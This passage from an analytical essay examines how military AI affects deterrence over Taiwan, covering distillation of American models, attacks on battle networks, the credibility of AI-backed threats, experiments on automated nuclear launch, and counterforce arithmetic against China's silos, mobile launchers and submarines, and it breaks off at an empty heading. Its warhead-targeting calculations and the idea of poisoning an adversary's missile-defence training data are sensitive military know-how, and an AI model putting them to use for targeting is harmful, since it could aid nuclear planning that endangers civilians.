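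China's AI also changes the denial argument, because both sides are getting better at finding ships. If neither fleet can survive near Taiwan, a landing fails, since China has to bring its army across the water. But a blockade would then favour China, because Taiwan needs ships to get through.

### Attacking the network

PLA doctrine expects wars between whole systems of weapons, sensors and command posts. Stokes (2024) notes in *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People’s Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition* that Chinese scholars call this "systems confrontation" and believe winning it requires "systems destruction warfare". The PLA would attack communications, sensors and headquarters to paralyse the enemy, instead of destroying its forces one by one. The Pentagon considers this the main theory behind China's way of war.

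The more either side gains from its network, the more its enemy gains by disrupting it. In the invented example, disrupting the network saved as many Chinese ships as destroying two-thirds of the American missiles would have. China could also attack civilian systems that American forces rely on. *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a July 2026 exercise in which members of Congress rehearsed their response to simulated cyberattacks on American infrastructure.

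When the links fail, a force first loses current information, but its planning software can keep producing neat plans from the old data. The force may also have too few staff. If 20 people with Maven have replaced a targeting cell of 2,000, they cannot do the same work by hand when the system stops. A force that used AI to check its staff's work would cope better than one that used it to replace them.

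Backup links help only if they are independent. If each of three independent links has a 50% chance of failing, all three fail one time in eight. If all three run through a single server with the same 50% risk, the force is cut off at least half the time. Planners can also install models on ships and drones to run without a connection, but those models would then lack data from distant sensors.

It is unclear which side would suffer more. China would fight close to home and could use cables on its own territory, while American forces would depend on satellites and links across thousands of kilometres of ocean. But the PLA leaves fewer decisions to junior officers, so cutting its units off from headquarters could do more harm. Chinese military researchers already worry about attacks on their computing centres and power plants.

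### How long an American lead would last

American commanders increasingly use AI models that anyone can pay to use, including competitors. Through distillation, competitors can train a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher" without access to the teacher's code. *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) cites a 2023 case in which Stanford researchers produced a capable student for $600. It also reports that the gap between the best American and Chinese models on the Arena leaderboard had shrunk from 17% in 2023 to 2.7%. Arena ranks models by which answers users prefer, so it is a poor measure of how well they would perform military tasks such as finding submarines.

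The US lead in military AI also depends on how quickly each side fields new models. It is roughly the time China needs to match a model, plus the time the PLA needs to field it, minus the time the Pentagon needs to field the original. Suppose China needs six months to match a model and the PLA takes a year to field it. The US lead is then 17 months if the Pentagon fields the original in one month, but only six months if the Pentagon also takes a year. This is the best argument for the Pentagon's 30-day target, as long as the models it fields that quickly work.

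Distillation cannot copy all of Maven's value, which comes partly from classified images, connections to weapons and years of use by soldiers. A Chinese company cannot obtain these by questioning a chatbot. The PLA also still wants American-designed chips, according to Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul. But they write in Foreign Affairs that technological advantages "may be hard won but ultimately short-lived" (Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul (2026), *China’s AI Arsenal*). An American lead may therefore last long enough to matter in one crisis, but Washington could not count on it for a decade.

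### Would Beijing hold back?

Wang and colleagues quote researchers at a PLA university who warn that a "hegemonic country" with many autonomous weapons would intervene abroad more readily. China's leaders, who would decide whether to attack, may not share this view of the United States. If they do, American AI already lowers their estimate of success, because so much depends on whether the United States intervenes. *China's AI Arsenal* also reports that Chinese leaders distrust the PLA's chain of command, which is one reason they want AI to advise them. An overconfident forecast from such a system could raise their estimate again.

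Recognising American strength might even make Beijing attack sooner. According to the closing-window argument, a country that expects its chances to get worse may fight while they are still good. The classic example is Japan, which attacked the United States in 1941 when it faced an oil embargo and a large American naval build-up. China could see a similar window now, before the United States has replaced its Tomahawks and built its drones.

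With the values used earlier for success (100), failure (−60) and waiting (0), a closing window is dangerous only if an attack today already looks worthwhile. At a 40% chance of success, attacking now is worth +4. If Beijing expects its chance to rise to 60% in five years, an attack then would be worth +36, so it waits. If it expects an American build-up to cut its chance to 30%, a later attack would be worth −12 and it would never launch one, so attacking now is the better choice. But if its chance today is only 35%, attacking now is worth −4, and Beijing waits even though the window is closing.

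The opposing view is that uncertainty makes leaders cautious. Nobody knows how two AI-equipped forces would perform against each other, and Park argues that the skill American forces have recently shown, and China's lack of combat experience since 1979, may preserve deterrence until stocks recover. In the example, if Beijing thinks its chance of success is equally likely to be 20% or 60%, an immediate attack is still worth +4 on average. If it can first find out which is true, it will attack only if the chance is 60%, which makes waiting worth +18 on average. Uncertainty therefore gives Beijing a reason to wait, at least while it expects to learn more and does not expect its chances to fall in the meantime. It may still attack later if what it learns is encouraging.

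It is also unclear whether China's window for an attack is closing. The Mitchell Institute concluded in April 2026 that the US Air Force, on its current path, could not reliably prevent an invasion by 2035, according to 19FortyFive. If Beijing believes that, it has a reason to wait. American weapons stocks should recover around 2030, but Chinese missiles and drones will have improved by then too. For Washington, the most dangerous approach would be to advertise a decisive capability years before it is ready while leaving today's shortages unfixed. Anti-ship missiles and drones that reach the region soon would lower China's chance of success during the years when the United States is weakest.

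## Whether threats backed by AI are believed

American AI lowers Beijing's estimate of its chance of success only if Beijing believes that the software works and that Washington would use it. In the earlier example, China's chance of success was 80% without American intervention and 20% with it, so even odds of intervention gave 50% overall. If AI cut the 20% to 10% and Beijing fully believed this, its estimate would fall to 45%. If Beijing thought the claim as likely to be false as true, the estimate would fall only to 47.5%. Without AI, the estimate would fall to 44% if Beijing put the odds of intervention at 60% instead of 50%.

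It is unusually hard to show an adversary how well software works. Analysts can count aircraft carriers and missile silos in satellite images, but they cannot tell from those images how well a program identifies ships. The program's performance also depends on data that outsiders never see, and can change with the next update. Publishing evidence of that performance would often destroy the advantage, because the PLA could then build decoys that mimic the cues the American software uses.

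### Reveal or conceal

*Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) describes the problem of using secret military capabilities in general to deter an adversary. A capability that stays hidden cannot deter. Announcing it without proof may not be believed, and proving it lets the adversary work on a countermeasure. In the 1960s, for example, the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines and kept this secret. After a spy ring gave the secret away, the United States took years to recover some of the ability it had lost.

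Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, summed up the Pentagon's policy in 2016: "We will reveal for deterrence, and we will conceal for war-fighting advantage." Green and Long would choose between the two by asking how hard the capability is to replace and how easily the adversary could counter it. In 1983 the Reagan administration published intercepted Soviet radio traffic to show that Moscow was lying about a Korean airliner it had shot down. The interception method was useful but not unique, and changing their communications would have cost the Soviets a lot. The United States reportedly kept quiet about a programme from the same period for disrupting Soviet command systems, because Moscow could have fixed the weaknesses fairly easily.

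By these tests, the Pentagon should keep secret the cues its detection models rely on, since a decoy maker could easily exploit them. It can be more open about how quickly its staffs plan or how few people they need, because the PLA's main way to counter fast planning is to attack the network, which it already intends to do.

A state can also show what a capability achieves while hiding how it works. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft were real, but apparently fed them false details about the technology. As late as 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system for countering stealth. Before the war with Iran, a Chinese firm similarly published images showing the positions of American carriers and aircraft in the Middle East, and advertised its AI. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the firm is not part of China's military but holds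 a certificate that the PLA requires of its suppliers. The images showed Washington that others could track its forces, whether or not Beijing had approved their release.

A rival can also draw conclusions from when a state reveals a capability. *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, by Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu, uses a formal model to identify situations in which a state might reveal a secret capability during a crisis. One is when the state wants to make up for weakness on the battlefield. If the United States displayed its AI while its missile stocks were low, Beijing could therefore see the display as an attempt to hide the shortage.

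### The 2024 announcement

Officials called the Pentagon's first basic version of CJADC2, announced in February 2024, a signal to China (Demarest 2024, *Pentagon's CJADC2 milestone is signal to China, officials say*). Colonel Matthew Strohmeyer, who led the experiments behind it, said its real-world use "should show" that the department was changing fast enough to rival any competitor. Officials said combatant commands were using the system but did not say exactly where. They described it as a combination of existing software and data feeds, and Strohmeyer credited some of the new insights to pooling data, "AI aside".

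This announcement came without proof, a problem Green and Long warn about. It gave Beijing no measure of performance, and GAO's public audit later showed that the Pentagon itself had no way to measure progress. Because Chinese analysts can read such audits, it is hard for the United States to bluff about software, though a favourable audit would be more convincing than anything a programme's own managers say.

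There is no public evidence that the announcement changed any Chinese estimate. China was already working on Multi-Domain Precision Warfare, its own concept for linking sensors and weapons. In December 2026, Senator Mike Rounds said that China was creating its own version of the Joint Fires Network much faster than expected (Trevithick, 2026, *China's Surging AI-Fueled 'Kill Web' Battle Networks*).

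### What Chinese analysts learned from Iran

The war with Iran was a much more convincing signal, because nobody could dismiss it as a staged test. The Australian Institute of International Affairs notes that eleven days after the war began, Admiral Cooper said publicly that AI helped his forces sift through vast amounts of data in seconds. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that other senior officials spoke openly about Maven's role.

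Chinese military researchers seem to have taken the technology seriously. Tye Graham, a retired US Army officer, surveys their writing in Breaking Defense's *What China's PLA says it is learning from the Iran war* (2026). Theorists at China's National University of Defense Technology discussed Maven and described AI being used at every stage of finding and striking targets. Xu Fangming of the PLA's Academy of Military Science argued that the war had sped up a shift from "human-led linear killing" to AI-enabled networks.

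They also studied its weaknesses. Kuang Lasheng, another researcher at the academy, attributes the fast targeting to years of spying, surveillance and rehearsal before the war, and warns that powerful algorithms are of little use with outdated information. A PLA planner could conclude that Maven would do worse against an opponent who moves and hides more than Iran did. Two of Kuang's colleagues repeat the PLA's familiar lesson that it should attack an enemy's networks. A think tank linked to China's Ministry of State Security pointed out that data centres become physical targets as AI does more of the targeting.

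Graham cautions that none of this proves a change in Chinese doctrine or purchasing. Many of the researchers had also been promoting "intelligentized" warfare for years, which gave them a reason to see the war as confirming their ideas.

Chinese judgements of American resolve were harsher. Yang Zi of RSIS, a Singapore institute, reports in its *150 Days of Iran War* (2026) that Chinese analysts saw limits in President Trump's leadership, American weapons stocks and US alliances. Yang thinks the American operation in Venezuela had enhanced the US military's reputation but the Iran war damaged it, and that the damage could encourage hawks in Beijing to test Washington's commitments. In the column *8 takeaways from the US-Iran war* (2026), Zhou, a retired PLA senior colonel, also writes that American alliances are crumbling.

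In *What the Iran War Taught China About Fighting the United States*, Ewers and Schiffer accept that the US military achieved each of its objectives and that a major war would be catastrophic for China. But they think Iran showed Beijing how to pressure Washington through shipping and energy prices, without an invasion. This is an American inference about Chinese thinking, though it fits what Yang reports. If both are right, the war impressed Beijing with American targeting but lowered its opinion of American staying power. In the example above, a ten-point drop in the odds of intervention would more than cancel the gain from Beijing fully believing in the AI.

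A display of military strength can also lose its effect as a rival adapts. Kumar (2026), in *Chinese Lessons from the US-Israel-Iran War in 2026*, recalls that the Gulf War of 1990–91 showed Beijing how obsolete its arsenal was, and that the later war in Iraq pushed the PLA towards joint commands. These displays of American strength helped start the reforms that have since eroded the US advantage.

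### The CSIS experiment

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* tested how knowledge of a rival's AI affects decisions in a crisis. In early 2023, 29 people with at least ten years of experience in national security played the leaders of Green State, a fictional nuclear power. Green's treaty ally, Orange State, had a maritime dispute with Purple State, a nuclear rival. The organisers randomly divided the players into two groups and gave both the same account of the crisis and the military balance. One group also learned the extent of Purple's AI, while the other knew only that Purple had some. Neither group knew that Purple's moves were scripted to escalate whatever the players did.

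In the first round, each player chose three responses from a menu of 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic measures. The groups did not differ significantly in the mix or the average severity of their choices, and no player relied on military measures alone. Players who did not know the extent of Purple's AI chose mid-range measures to probe it 60% of the time, compared with 36% in the other group.

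Purple then fired missiles at an airfield and a naval base in Orange, killing four Green advisers. In the third round it launched widespread attacks on both countries, hit Green's early-warning radars and threatened to use nuclear weapons. In both rounds, the players chose a military response and which part of Purple's network to target. Players who knew about Purple's AI tended to target its decision-making and data processing, hoping to slow it down, although they worried that data centres often share sites with civilian power and telecoms. The others preferred to hit weapons, because they could not tell what an attack on unknown algorithms would achieve. These differences were not statistically significant, and the groups gave similar estimates of the nuclear risk.

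One significant difference appeared in the third round, when the players who did not know the extent of Purple's AI hit back harder with conventional weapons because they thought a heavy blow would stop the fighting.

CSIS says the first-round result contradicts the view that AI is inherently escalatory, but 29 players are too few to show that. If 5 of 15 players in one group and 9 of 14 in the other had escalated, the rates would be 33% and 64%, but a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 14% of the time, so it would not be statistically significant. Purple also had AI in both groups, so the game compared levels of knowledge and did not test how players respond to a rival without AI.

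The one positive result could be due to chance, because CSIS reports at least six comparisons between the groups. If each had a 5% risk of a false positive and they were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 26%. The result still deserves a larger test with more players from outside the United States, as CSIS recommends. If it held up, secrecy about AI would have a drawback that Green and Long's tests leave out, because a rival who cannot judge the software may attack the weapons harder.

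The discussions are informative even with so few players. Players who were unsure about Purple's AI wanted more diplomacy and surveillance, though some feared that the surveillance would alarm Purple.

### Automation as a commitment

A leader can also use automation to make a threat more believable. The economist Thomas Schelling compared nuclear crises to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws the steering wheel out of the car, the other must swerve to avoid a crash. A computer that launches missiles when an enemy crosses a line would have a similar effect, because fear of retaliation would not stop the launch.

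In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested this idea in three survey experiments in the United Kingdom. In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia and threatens a nuclear attack if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against its troops. In one version, President Putin would decide whether to launch. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically, and British and American intelligence confirms that Russia has switched it on. Members of the public each read one version, while members of parliament (MPs) read both in random order.

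| Effect of automating the threat | 800 members of the public, 2023 | About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | 117 MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia would carry it out | 12.3 points higher | higher | no difference (about 39% in both) |
| Support for defying it | lower | no significant difference | about 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of an accidental launch | over 13 points higher | higher | no significant difference |

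In the first experiment, 20% of respondents strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 10.9% for the ordinary one. The second experiment removed a sentence saying that a computer would make the final decision, which made the contrast less stark. The oddest result is that automation made the MPs readier to back down without making the threat more credible to them. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less certain of their estimates or thought an automated threat would be easier to cite as a reason for backing down.

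*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026) calls the effects "meaningful but modest". It also acknowledges that a real government would struggle to prove that such a system exists, because it would be unlikely to share the source code and would have good reason to bluff. The experiments avoided this problem by stipulating that intelligence agencies had confirmed the system. They also measured British reactions to Russia, so they are weak evidence of how Chinese leaders would respond to the United States.

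An obvious objection to automating launch is that a state that does so gives up its ability to stop a war neither side wants. If an automated launch system made a rival nine percentage points more likely to back down but carried a 1% risk of launching by mistake, it would be worth having only if an accidental nuclear war were less than nine times as bad as losing the dispute. Schwartz and Horowitz themselves advise NATO countries against such systems.

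With conventional weapons the stakes are lower, but the dilemma is the same. The United States could set drones in the Taiwan Strait to attack any landing ship that crossed a certain line. Beijing would then have less reason to doubt the threat, because the attack would not depend on an American president giving the order at the time. If the president could call the drones off, much of that doubt would return. If the president could not, the drones might sink ships that had already turned back.

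### Uncrewed forces and allied confidence

Replacing crews with machines could also make the United States look less committed. A Chinese attack on an American warship would kill sailors and put the president under great pressure to respond, while losing a few drones might not create that pressure. In the war game behind RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), crewed systems seemed to deter better than uncrewed ones. But the game also suggested that replacing crewed systems with uncrewed ones might not look like a weaker commitment, and players changed how much autonomy they gave their machines to signal resolve. RAND calls the study exploratory.

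Zegart argues in *Cheap fights, credible threats* that the low cost of using drones can make threats more believable. A country can keep up a drone campaign for a long time, so its opponent cannot count on outlasting it. In Zegart's survey of 259 foreign military officers, costly signals were less credible than theorists had assumed.

For Taiwan, both views may be partly right. Drones could make Beijing surer that the United States would intervene, but less sure that it would do enough. If Beijing saw a 50% chance of intervention, and expected to succeed 80% of the time without it and 20% of the time against it, it would put its overall chance of success at 50%. If drones raised the perceived chance of intervention to 80%, but a mostly uncrewed intervention left China a 40% chance of success, the overall estimate would be 48%, almost the same as before.

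Threats backed by American AI also have to be credible to allies, who worry about being drawn into a war as well as being abandoned. In a simulated crisis over Taiwan run by the United States Studies Centre in Australia, the American team had to show resolve without making its allies fear that it would drag them into a war. Sukin's *How Credible Nuclear Security Guarantees Backfire* uses a survey experiment in the United Kingdom to argue that even a believable guarantee can backfire with the ally it protects. Automating a commitment could therefore alarm Japan even if it made the commitment more credible to China.

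No published survey or war game appears to have measured how far Japanese or Taiwanese officials would trust American decisions made with AI. The nearest evidence comes from a Taiwan exercise described by the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese institute, in which the American team agreed on plans quickly and made decisions very differently from Japan's. The exercise did not involve AI, but planning tools that speed up only the American side would probably widen that difference.

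Secrecy makes trust even harder. Green and Long report that even in classified American war games, many participants may learn only that a secret capability exists and will work. One participant called this "magic pixie dust". Allied officials usually know even less. Washington could privately show them more than it shows Beijing, but this would risk leaks. Otherwise, a Japanese prime minister might have to decide within hours whether to let American forces attack from bases in Japan, based on a target list that nobody in Tokyo could check.

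## Whether China's nuclear forces would survive

The sensors and software that could help American forces find Chinese ships could also help them find Chinese nuclear missiles. To deter a nuclear attack, China relies on its second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a first strike. If China lost this ability, the United States could threaten it at much less risk to itself, and Chinese leaders in a crisis might feel they had to fire their missiles before the United States destroyed them.

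A counterforce attack targets nuclear weapons and their command systems rather than cities. Beijing fears that AI-aided tracking would find China's mobile launchers and submarines, precise weapons would destroy most of its missiles, and missile defence would stop the rest.

### What a first strike would leave

If China has *N* warheads that can reach the United States, a first strike destroys a share *s* of them and the defence stops a share *d* of the survivors, then *N*(1 − *s*)(1 − *d*) warheads arrive. All the figures in this table are invented:

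| Invented case | Chinese warheads | Left to fire | Arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike destroys 90%, defence stops 70% | 200 | 20 | 6 |
| The same, with twice the arsenal | 400 | 40 | 12 |
| Strike destroys 95%, defence stops 70% | 200 | 10 | 3 |
| Strike destroys 95%, defence stops 85% | 200 | 10 | 1.5 |
| The same, with four times the arsenal | 800 | 40 | 6 |
| China launches everything before the strike lands | 200 | 200 | 60 |

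Small improvements in an American strike matter a great deal once the strike is already very effective. If the share of Chinese warheads destroyed rises from 90% to 95%, China needs 400 warheads instead of 200 to land six. If the share rises from 50% to 55%, an arsenal of 200 needs only 22 more warheads to land as many as before. A cautious Chinese planner who doesn't know whether the true figure is 90% or 95% has to plan for 95%, so uncertainty can double the arsenal China needs even if American forces haven't improved.

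The table assumes that the United States could destroy the same share of a larger force. In practice it would need more weapons to hit more targets, so the table might understate how much a build-up would help China. Launching early would help most, because 200 warheads at once would probably overwhelm a defence that could stop 70% of 20.

### Silos

AI matters least for silos, because ordinary satellite images show where they are. Silos have become more vulnerable mainly because missiles are more accurate. Lieber and Press (2017) argue in *The New Era of Counterforce* that technology is undermining states' ability to hide and protect their nuclear weapons. The Belfer Center's summary of their article, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, says that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and has about a 90% chance now.

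Press, in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, calculates that two warheads from a land-based Minuteman III missile had a 79% chance of destroying a silo in 1985 and have about a 96% chance today. China has built some 320 silos for solid-fuel missiles in three desert fields since 2020. At 96%, a strike with 640 warheads would leave about 13 silos intact. Planners used to avoid aiming more than two warheads at one silo because the first explosions could destroy the warheads that arrived later, but Press thinks better accuracy has greatly reduced this problem. If misses are independent, a third warhead per silo would leave only two or three silos. That would take 960 warheads, more than half of the long-range warheads the United States has deployed.

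AI might help the United States work out which silos hold missiles. If only 100 did and the United States knew which ones, aiming two warheads at each would take 200 warheads, instead of the 640 needed to target every silo. But it is hard to tell from above whether a silo is loaded. The Pentagon says China has probably loaded more than 100 of them, yet Kristensen and colleagues searched images from several commercial satellite companies and found no widespread loading.

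Press also expects conventional weapons to replace nuclear weapons in some counterforce strikes, which might make leaders less reluctant to order them. For now, Kristensen and colleagues write, the silo fields are too far inland for American conventional cruise missiles to reach.

### Road-mobile missiles

AI could make a bigger difference against mobile missiles. According to FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020), the United States, China and Russia use the search for them as a model for bringing AI into their kill chains. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had great difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. The United States now has better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors, and AI to sort their data. On an 80,000 Hours podcast, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment pointed out that China parades its launchers through Beijing, which provides pictures for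 training the software.

Even if AI finds a launcher, it can drive away while the warhead is in flight. Suppose a warhead destroys any launcher within 4 km, an area of about 50 km². If an hour passes between the last sighting and the explosion, a launcher travelling at 40 km/h could be anywhere within 5,000 km², and covering that area would take 100 warheads. If AI removed every delay except a 30-minute flight from the United States, 25 warheads would be enough. With a 15-minute flight from a submarine, about six would be enough.

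Attacking 100 moving launchers would take 2,500 warheads launched from the United States, which is more than the country has deployed, or about 600 launched from submarines. Steering the warheads in flight would reduce these numbers. But Press explains that American nuclear missiles generally do not accept outside guidance signals, partly because an enemy could use the link to corrupt the weapon.

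China can also make its launchers harder to find. Lalwani lists netting over roads, decoys, and short moves at night or under cloud. In a war, China could attack the tracking satellites. *Hide and Seek*, a doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, concluded that cheap or existing countermeasures would probably keep space-based radar from threatening mobile missiles. MacDonald (2023), in *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, adds that other scholars underestimate how hard tracking is because they implicitly assume crews will operate their launchers poorly.

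Press objects that sceptics tend to test each sensor alone. During the Cold War, American forces combined many sensors, spent years learning Soviet routes and habits, and practised following Soviet forces on patrol. A net that hides a launcher from radar may not hide its radio signals or its usual stopping places. Press's argument is a good reason not to rely on any single countermeasure, but it doesn't show that the United States could find every launcher on the same day. Kristensen and colleagues think it is impossible to stop China from retaliating with at least some missiles, because China can spread launchers through tunnels across vast mountain areas.

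### Submarines

China has six missile submarines, which operate from one base on Hainan island and carry 12 missiles each. American officials have told Kristensen and colleagues that the submarines carry nuclear warheads on intermittent patrols, though nobody has confirmed this. If the United States attacked when only one submarine was at sea, it could destroy the other five in port and leave China with 12 sea-based missiles.

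Finding that one submarine would still be very hard. Seawater blocks radar, and only low-frequency sound travels far through it. The ocean distorts that sound, and ship noise mixes with it. AI could combine faint clues from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellite images of any wake the submarine leaves on the surface. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, proposes large constellations of satellites with radar and lasers, and underwater drones to follow what they find. Pimpale writes that some lasers can detect submarines down to 200 metres, which covers typical operating depths.

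These methods have limits that better software cannot remove. The lasers need clear weather, and wakes are visible only in certain conditions. Winter-Levy notes that most underwater drones have little endurance and can communicate covertly only over short distances. A navy can also confuse listeners by playing recordings of a submarine underwater. China's submarines can stay near home, where its navy can protect them and sabotage foreign sensors. Winter-Levy cites the researcher Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain a reliable retaliatory force for at least 20 years.

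Press is less confident, because the United States trailed every deployed Soviet missile submarine during parts of the Cold War. Soviet submarines were relatively noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean, and Chinese ones would have to pass between islands to reach the open Pacific. Moscow often did not know how exposed its submarines were. China could have the same problem if the United States improved the software that analyses existing sonar data, since Beijing would see no new satellites or ships.

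### Command systems and stored warheads

An attacker could also try to stop the order to retaliate. AI might help track mobile command posts, but Winter-Levy thinks cyberattacks are the most plausible way for AI to threaten a nuclear command system. They could disable early-warning systems or delay orders long enough for other weapons to destroy the missiles. But the attacker could not test its software on the real network without risking discovery, and a discovered intrusion might look like the start of a war. AI also would not help much against the deepest bunkers, some of which are 700 metres underground, because they are hard to destroy even when the attacker knows where they are.

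Some countries have prepared for the loss of their leaders. British submarine captains carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may tell them to retaliate, and the Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to trigger retaliation automatically. China has announced nothing comparable. In an April 2026 report to a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it described its nuclear command as "highly centralized" under the Central Military Commission, which runs its armed forces. Centralisation reduces the risk of an unauthorised launch, but it gives an attacker more to gain from cutting the commission's communications.

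China also keeps nearly all its warheads separate from their launchers, many of them in a central store in the Qinling mountains, so a surprise attack could catch most of the force unready. Kristensen and colleagues think an attack would more likely follow a period of tension, when China would have time to fit the warheads. But AI-aided surveillance might detect the warheads being moved.

### Defence against the survivors

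Missile defence looks more threatening to China after a US first strike, when fewer Chinese missiles are left to intercept. The space-based layer whose cost the Congressional Budget Office estimated could engage only about ten missiles launched together. It would be of little use against China's whole force but could matter against 20 surviving missiles. Press warns that better defences could "mop up" the survivors. New radars on American warships are 35 times more sensitive than their predecessors, so each ship can protect a larger area and has more chance to check whether one interceptor has hit before firing another.

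China could spoil the data used to train US missile-defence AI by changing how its missiles behave in tests it expects the United States to observe. This would make it harder for the AI to tell warheads from decoys. China is also developing weapons that could avoid parts of the defence. In 2021 it tested a system that flew about 40,000 km around the world and carried a hypersonic glide vehicle. Such a weapon could approach from an unexpected direction.

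### Three views of the danger

Lieber and Press argue that nuclear forces are getting harder to protect, especially for weaker countries with small arsenals, though they think secure forces are still possible. They recommend that the United States improve its counterforce weapons and avoid cutting its arsenal. They think restraint would achieve little, because American forces need the same sensors and precise weapons for conventional war and will keep improving them anyway.

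Winter-Levy and Lalwani think AI will probably not end nuclear deterrence. An attacker would have to find and destroy silos, launchers and submarines almost simultaneously, without ever having tested the whole operation. The defender can often respond with simple measures such as decoys and netting, so it does not need equally good AI. They still expect a costly and dangerous competition. A country that drives its launchers faster, or lets junior commanders order a launch, makes its force harder to destroy but also raises the risk of an accident.

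Pimpale argues that a large AI lead could make a successful first strike affordable by the mid-2030s. The argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the cost of an extra weapon with the cost of countering it. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, the attacker can add missiles more cheaply than the defender can counter them. If AI cut the interceptor's cost to $100,000, the defender would have the advantage. The same savings could pay for satellites that hunt submarines and launchers. Pimpale adds that accurate, low-yield weapons could cut deaths from a first strike from millions to tens of thousands, which might make leaders more willing to order one.

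Pimpale's own figures cast doubt on savings of that size. At two American launch companies, research and development takes 28–48% of spending, administration 21–22% and production the rest. If AI cut the first two by 90% and left production unchanged, total costs would fall by roughly 45–60%. For a tenfold reduction, production costs would also have to fall by about 90%. Pimpale thinks much of the production cost is also office work, citing a satellite navigation device that sells for over $100,000 but may contain parts worth a few thousand. This may be true of specialised components, but workers would still have to weld and assemble the rockets, and the forecast does not depend on better robots.

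The disagreement is largely about whether American AI would improve faster than China could adapt. The satellites and interceptors that Pimpale describes would take years to build, and China would be able to watch the work. The United States would have to keep its lead in AI for that long, but the gap between American and Chinese models on the Arena leaderboard has been shrinking. A sudden advance in analysing data that the United States already collects would leave China less time to respond. Winter-Levy and Lalwani take this possibility seriously, though they expect testing and political caution to slow any government that wanted to exploit it.

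### How few warheads can deter

In the first example, the defence has a 70% chance of stopping each of the 20 surviving warheads, so an average of six reach the United States. If the chances are independent, the probability of stopping all 20 is less than one in 1,000. Even if only two warheads survived the first strike, there would be a 51% chance that at least one got through.

But the average doesn't show how widely the outcomes could vary. If a single flaw in the tracking software would make the whole attack fail, there might be a 90% chance of destroying all 200 warheads and a 10% chance of destroying none. That too leaves 20 survivors on average, but either no warheads would arrive or about 60 would. Lalwani doubts that a president would trust an AI system to locate every Chinese weapon.

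Many academics hold that a few surviving warheads are enough to deter, because no political aim is worth losing several cities. Mao Zedong reasoned similarly when he told the Soviet ambassador in 1958 that four hydrogen bombs could completely destroy a country like West Germany. Zhang (2026) quotes the remark in *China's Nuclear Buildup* as evidence of how China's early leaders thought about the size of their force.

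The opposing school favors damage limitation, which has long been American policy. Its supporters see a huge difference between losing two cities and losing 20. They also argue that an adversary will take American threats more seriously if it believes the United States could limit the damage to itself. In a war over Taiwan, that belief might make Beijing less sure that its nuclear weapons would keep Washington from escalating, but it could also make Beijing fear an American first strike.

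Press points out that almost all nuclear-armed states have rejected the comforting view for their own forces and sought assured retaliation. China was the exception for decades, but Press thinks it has now joined them. This helps explain why Chinese planners, who have to consider a reckless opponent in the middle of a war, may still think their arsenal is too small even if it would probably deter an American president.

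### What China has built and said

China had about 290 warheads in 2019 and has more than doubled its stockpile since. In addition to the 320 desert silos, it is building 30 for older liquid-fuel missiles. *China's nuclear stockpile growing as disarmament era ends* (Choi, 2026) reports that the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute thinks China may be deploying more of its warheads.

China's nuclear build-up has had problems. In early 2024, American intelligence reported that corruption had left some silos with faulty lids. That spring, Kristensen and colleagues saw covers over more than 30 silos at one field. They think the covers hid repairs. The Pentagon also reported slower warhead production through 2024.

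China seems to be moving towards launch on warning, which means firing missiles when sensors indicate an attack, before enemy warheads land. The PLA calls this an "early warning counterstrike". The Pentagon believes the loaded silos are very likely meant to support it, according to Breaking Defense's *China military buildup leaves US increasingly vulnerable* (2025). China probably had five early-warning satellites by early 2025. The Pentagon estimates that China can detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds and issue an alert in three to four minutes (Erickson, 2025). About 26 minutes of a 30-minute flight would then remain. Pimpale notes that a submarine missile on a low trajectory could cover 2,000 km in ten minutes, which would leave about six.

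Chinese forces have also practised launching quickly. In December 2024 they fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession, according to the Arms Control Association's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity*. In a 2021 exercise, a missile battalion learned that an enemy strike would "kill" it in five minutes, and its commander ordered an immediate launch instead of an evacuation. It is unclear from the published account whether the unit had a nuclear role.

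Kristensen and colleagues caution that none of this proves a formal change of policy. China may want the ability to launch quickly in a crisis without planning to fire on warning alone. Officially, it still promises never to use nuclear weapons first, though Chinese officials have said privately in the past that it reserves the right to do so if conventional weapons strike its nuclear forces. In its November 2025 white paper, China says it keeps its forces "at the minimum level required for national security", which it has never defined, and will never join a nuclear arms race.

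China has criticised Golden Dome more directly. In May 2025, China and Russia jointly condemned the programme as deeply destabilising and stressed the link between offensive and defensive weapons. After President Trump presented its design later that month, the Chinese foreign ministry urged the United States to abandon it, warning that it could turn space into a battlefield and start an arms race.

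### How much of the build-up AI explains

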